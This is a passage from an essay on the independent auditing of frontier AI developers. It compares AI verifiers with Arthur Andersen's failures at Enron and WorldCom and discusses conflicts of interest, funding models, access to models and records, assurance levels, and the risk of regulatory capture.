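Giving in is then profitable if 1 > 4p, that is, if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. If discovery drove away the fifth client too, L would be 5 and the verifier's threshold would fall to 20 percent. For Andersen as a whole, also with r = 1, the threshold was about 0.6 percent.

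With n equal clients the threshold is 1/(n − 1), so a verifier would need about 180 clients to have as much to lose, relative to one client, as Andersen did. If a verifier had five equal clients, each would provide 20 percent of its fees, which exceeds the accountants' 15 percent limit for one client. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers, concede that auditors in such a small industry may struggle to stay below 10 or 15 percent. They suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work. Other work would help only if the customers for that work would also leave after a scandal.

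There seems to be no public case of an AI verifier changing a finding to keep a fee. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because verifiers usually work under confidential contracts.

The safeguard that fits best is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own verifiers. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, recommended this before the current generation of AI evaluators had done much work. They reviewed evidence from other industries, including the Gujarat experiment, and concluded that a regulator or accreditation body should pick the auditor, or that a central fund should pay it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, work out how this could operate:

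1. The law makes developers pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their systems require.
2. An oversight body decides which verifiers are qualified.
3. A separately governed fund administrator assigns a verifier to each job and pays it. Neither developers nor verifiers have any say in running the fund.
4. The administrator keeps a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original verifier can veto.

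Assigning verifiers to developers brings r in the formula close to zero, because a developer can't dismiss a verifier it didn't hire. Repeat tests raise p. With both in place, it would matter much less that a verifier has only five clients.

But verifiers would then depend on the administrator for all their work, and a government that disliked strict findings could cut the administrator's budget, as the SEC has cut the PCAOB's. A voluntary fund could still depend on the companies that pay into it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A fund administrator at least has less reason than a developer to want a favourable finding about a particular model.

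Brundage and colleagues also consider other payers, including insurers, business customers and an industry levy. They don't recommend any one of them, because there is little evidence on how well each would work. Insurers look promising as payers for checks on accident risk, since they lose money if they underestimate it. They have much less reason to care whether a developer has overstated how much of its research AI does, because nobody will file a claim over that.

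### Selling the repair and the inspection

An AI company might pay a security firm to design its defences against misuse and then ask the same firm to test them for a public report. The firm would be checking its own work, as Andersen did with the Raptors. Irregular already sells developers both testing and other security services, although nobody has shown that this affected its results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats it as a serious conflict of interest when an auditor also acts as a consultant.

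The studies of consulting fees are disputed, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a study of private garages that test car emissions, which found that garages with more opportunities to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. They also cite a study of financial experts who report to companies facing a takeover, which found that the chance to sell other services had no effect on the quality of their work.

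Kalkar and colleagues want a ban, modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley, on verifiers selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. But finding a security flaw and fixing it often go together. In penetration testing, experts attack a system with its owner's permission and may then help to fix it over several rounds. Brundage and colleagues cite this as a model for AI audits. A strict ban could stop some of the field's scarcest experts from helping to fix the flaws they find.

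Kalkar and colleagues suggest a workable compromise in which the verifier describes the fault and the evidence that would show it has been fixed, and the developer works out the repair.

### When the lead auditor disagrees with a specialist

Checking an AI developer can require experts in biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive model behaviour, and few organisations have all of them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a lead auditor that hires specialist subcontractors and takes responsibility for the whole audit. A large professional services firm could fill that role.

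This is sensible, but it resembles the arrangement at Andersen, where David Duncan was responsible for the Enron audit and the Professional Standards Group only advised him. A lead firm that wanted to keep a developer happy could overrule a biologist who had no such motive. No case of this is known yet, perhaps because audits of this size hardly exist.

There is more evidence of developers overruling their own staff. Raji and colleagues point to Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, and to reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. A verifier that saw only a company's final report would not learn of such disputes, just as Enron's audit committee did not learn about Carl Bass.

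Several proposals would make objections harder to suppress. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes making a senior employee accountable for the developer's response to each finding. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and the developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. Kalkar and colleagues would send technical disputes to a panel of verifiers that had no part in the original evaluation, and keep unresolved ones visible in the record. Within an audit team, a similar rule could require the lead auditor to print a specialist's dissent beside the conclusion.

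A board can ignore a warning. Specialists can also be wrong, and AI testing is so unsettled that one expert's veto might delay a useful product for poor reasons. Publishing the dissent is milder than a veto because the developer can still go ahead, but the public would know about the objection.

### Who opens the ledger

AI developers can restrict what verifiers examine, much as WorldCom refused to let Andersen search its ledger. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. According to Charnock and colleagues, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

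Smaller obstacles can also spoil a test. Brundage and colleagues describe developers updating a model during an evaluation, or swapping in a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. The verifier may then not know which model it tested. Companies also often decline to promise that they won't train on a verifier's questions, and such training could inflate later results.

The problem predates today's chatbots. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of just one of its assessments. Raji and colleagues note that the auditor did not independently evaluate the company's data or models, and that HireVue controlled how the results reached the public.

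Charnock and colleagues recommend giving verifiers the same access as employees who do similar work, and a specific reason for every refusal. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions on disputed requests. But a legal right to information doesn't always secure it. When Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system, the agency relied on an outside developer for the data and failed to provide it completely or on time.

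Verifiers therefore also need a way to respond when a company withholds information. Kalkar and colleagues would let them report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Developers have a serious reason to resist broad access, because a leak could give a competitor or a hostile government their most valuable technology. Verifiers working inside the company may also come across secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the verifiers, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out of the building.

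Technology can remove part of the conflict. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model that kept both the model and the test questions secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose founder Miles Brundage led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, ran the test. AVERI put encrypted questions into a sealed computing environment at Google, and Google added its encrypted model. Both sides had approved the code beforehand, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

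This works well for finding out how a model answers a set of questions, but it would not reveal how a company classified its research records or whether its managers had ignored a warning.

### Taking the developer's word

Andersen trusted lists and letters from WorldCom's managers. An AI verifier does something similar when it accepts a developer's account of how it trained a model, or the developer's own test scores, as METR partly did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

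Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much an auditor takes on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | How the auditor works | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system over a few weeks or months and largely accepts what the company says | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spends months gathering direct evidence and repeats some of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
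| AAL-3 | Works for years with access to every system and decision | Tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously on the assumption that the company may be cheating | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

A January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and the two highest levels as not yet feasible. Andersen audited WorldCom for more than a decade, but its audits shared the main weakness of AAL-1.

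The remedy is substantive testing, in which the verifier checks a figure against the underlying records. To check Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26 percent of its research, a verifier could draw its own random sample of work records and rate them without seeing the company's ratings. It would also have to check that the records were complete. To check the share of computing power used for safety, it could compare the reported total with the machines' usage logs.

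Unannounced tests would also help. WorldCom moved $544 million out of an account after Andersen announced that it would test that account. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England, where patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced assessments among the options for AI developers.

The volume of records makes detailed checking difficult, however. The Hugging Face incident produced so much material that METR and Redwood had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A verifier that uses AI to read the logs must also check the AI, which is especially awkward if the company under review made it.

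### Where the comparison breaks down

At WorldCom, Andersen and KPMG agreed that the company had broken the accounting rules as soon as they both knew what it had done. AI verifiers have no equivalent of GAAP. No rule determines when Claude "leads" a piece of research, and Brundage and colleagues say that no detailed, universally accepted criteria for AI audits exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues think a verifier should disclose when there is no reliable method for answering a question. For many of developers' published figures, a verifier could confirm only that the company had followed its own stated method, which is a much weaker assurance than an audit opinion.

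AI verifiers also have no established licence to lose, though some states are starting to register or approve them. The law has not settled whom they would have to compensate for a careless report. Andersen and its accountants, by contrast, faced both lawsuits and the loss of their licences.

Brundage and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that a developer whose share price fell after a critical audit could sue a small verifier out of business. They want legal protection for good-faith work, as long as it doesn't leave both the developer and the auditor free of responsibility. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would make verifiers immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. In the formula, broad immunity reduces L, so a verifier loses less by giving in to the developer. It would be safer to protect verifiers from lawsuits by developers but leave them liable to people who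 relied on a negligent report.

Qualified verifiers are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI. Kalkar and colleagues add that many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with the developers' employees, which could produce a "monoculture". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists rotating assignments as one proposal for keeping auditors independent, but rotation does little if the next auditor used to work with the last one. Scarcity might give a verifier more bargaining power where the law requires an audit, since the developer would struggle to replace it, but a developer can stop voluntary audits altogether.

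Some errors in AI figures may never surface. False profits don't pay a company's bills, and both Enron and WorldCom went bankrupt. If Claude really led 18 percent of Anthropic's research instead of 26, no cash shortage would expose the error. By the time anyone thought to check again, the company would be using newer models. For figures like this, p could be far below 25 percent unless someone deliberately repeats the check. A failed safeguard is more likely to come to light, but perhaps only after the failure has done harm.

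For verifiers that charge nothing, such as METR, q in the formula stands for the value of future access, which they could lose by upsetting a developer. Replacing developers' fees with a central fund would not change that risk, but a legal right of access would.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a nonprofit think tank that wants to make auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". According to The Decoder, some of its $7.5 million in funding came from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these employees want more accountability. That may well be true, but an accountant would still want to know who the donors were.

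### Could governments do the checking?

A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's fees, and legislators could give it the power to demand access. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can move as fast as the industry or pay enough to keep the necessary experts, and they don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI. Their plan includes a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which could pay more than the civil service and revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

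Governments and private firms could also divide the work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Merlin Stein and others recommend using private auditors where the risks are low, the information is not very sensitive, and there are many audits to do. This implies that public bodies would take the most dangerous and secret cases.

A public body can miss problems even without commercial pressure. Raji and colleagues cite the US standards agency NIST, which regularly tested facial recognition software but for years did not measure how results differed between demographic groups. After outside researchers published an audit of such differences, NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. This is a good reason to let several kinds of verifier examine the same product.

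### The case against compulsory audits

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be financially independent of the developer, but the developer still hires it.

A weak audit could be worse than none if it makes people trust a dangerous product. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised "100%" accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal objections to how the company had collected photos of faces. A certificate could also help a company defend itself in court. Under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

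Supporters reply that reports can be more precise. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to cover only a particular version and use of a system, and Brundage and colleagues want the finding to lapse when the system changes significantly. This would help careful readers, but many people will see only the words "independently audited" in a press release.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A typical OpenAI researcher uses about $600 of computing a day, at the prices the company charges customers. At 250 days a year, seven such researchers use about $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit. The expense would be a much greater burden for a small company. Audits also take engineers and safety staff away from other work.

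A shortage of auditors could be more damaging than the fees. If the law requires more audits than competent people can carry out, developers will turn to whoever can produce a report, and a firm like BF Borgers could emerge in AI. Brundage and colleagues therefore want regular public figures on how many audits the industry can handle and how good they are, so that legislators don't require more than it can deliver. Insurers and large customers might create some demand for audits without a law, but a developer could still avoid one by forgoing the insurance and those customers.

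The hardest objection to answer is capture, in which the industry gains control of the people meant to check it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had given the agencies official status, and banks that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Compulsory audits likewise guarantee verifiers an income even if nobody trusts them. Some of the people calling for more audits would benefit too, since Kalkar and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI.

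Brundage and colleagues would reserve a substantial share of the supervisory board's seats for people from outside the AI and audit industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Such a board could still come under political pressure. But voluntary verification can be captured too, because a developer can decide whether to have an audit, who does it and what they see. The objection about capture is strongest against laws like the one in Illinois, which require an audit but let the developer choose its auditor.
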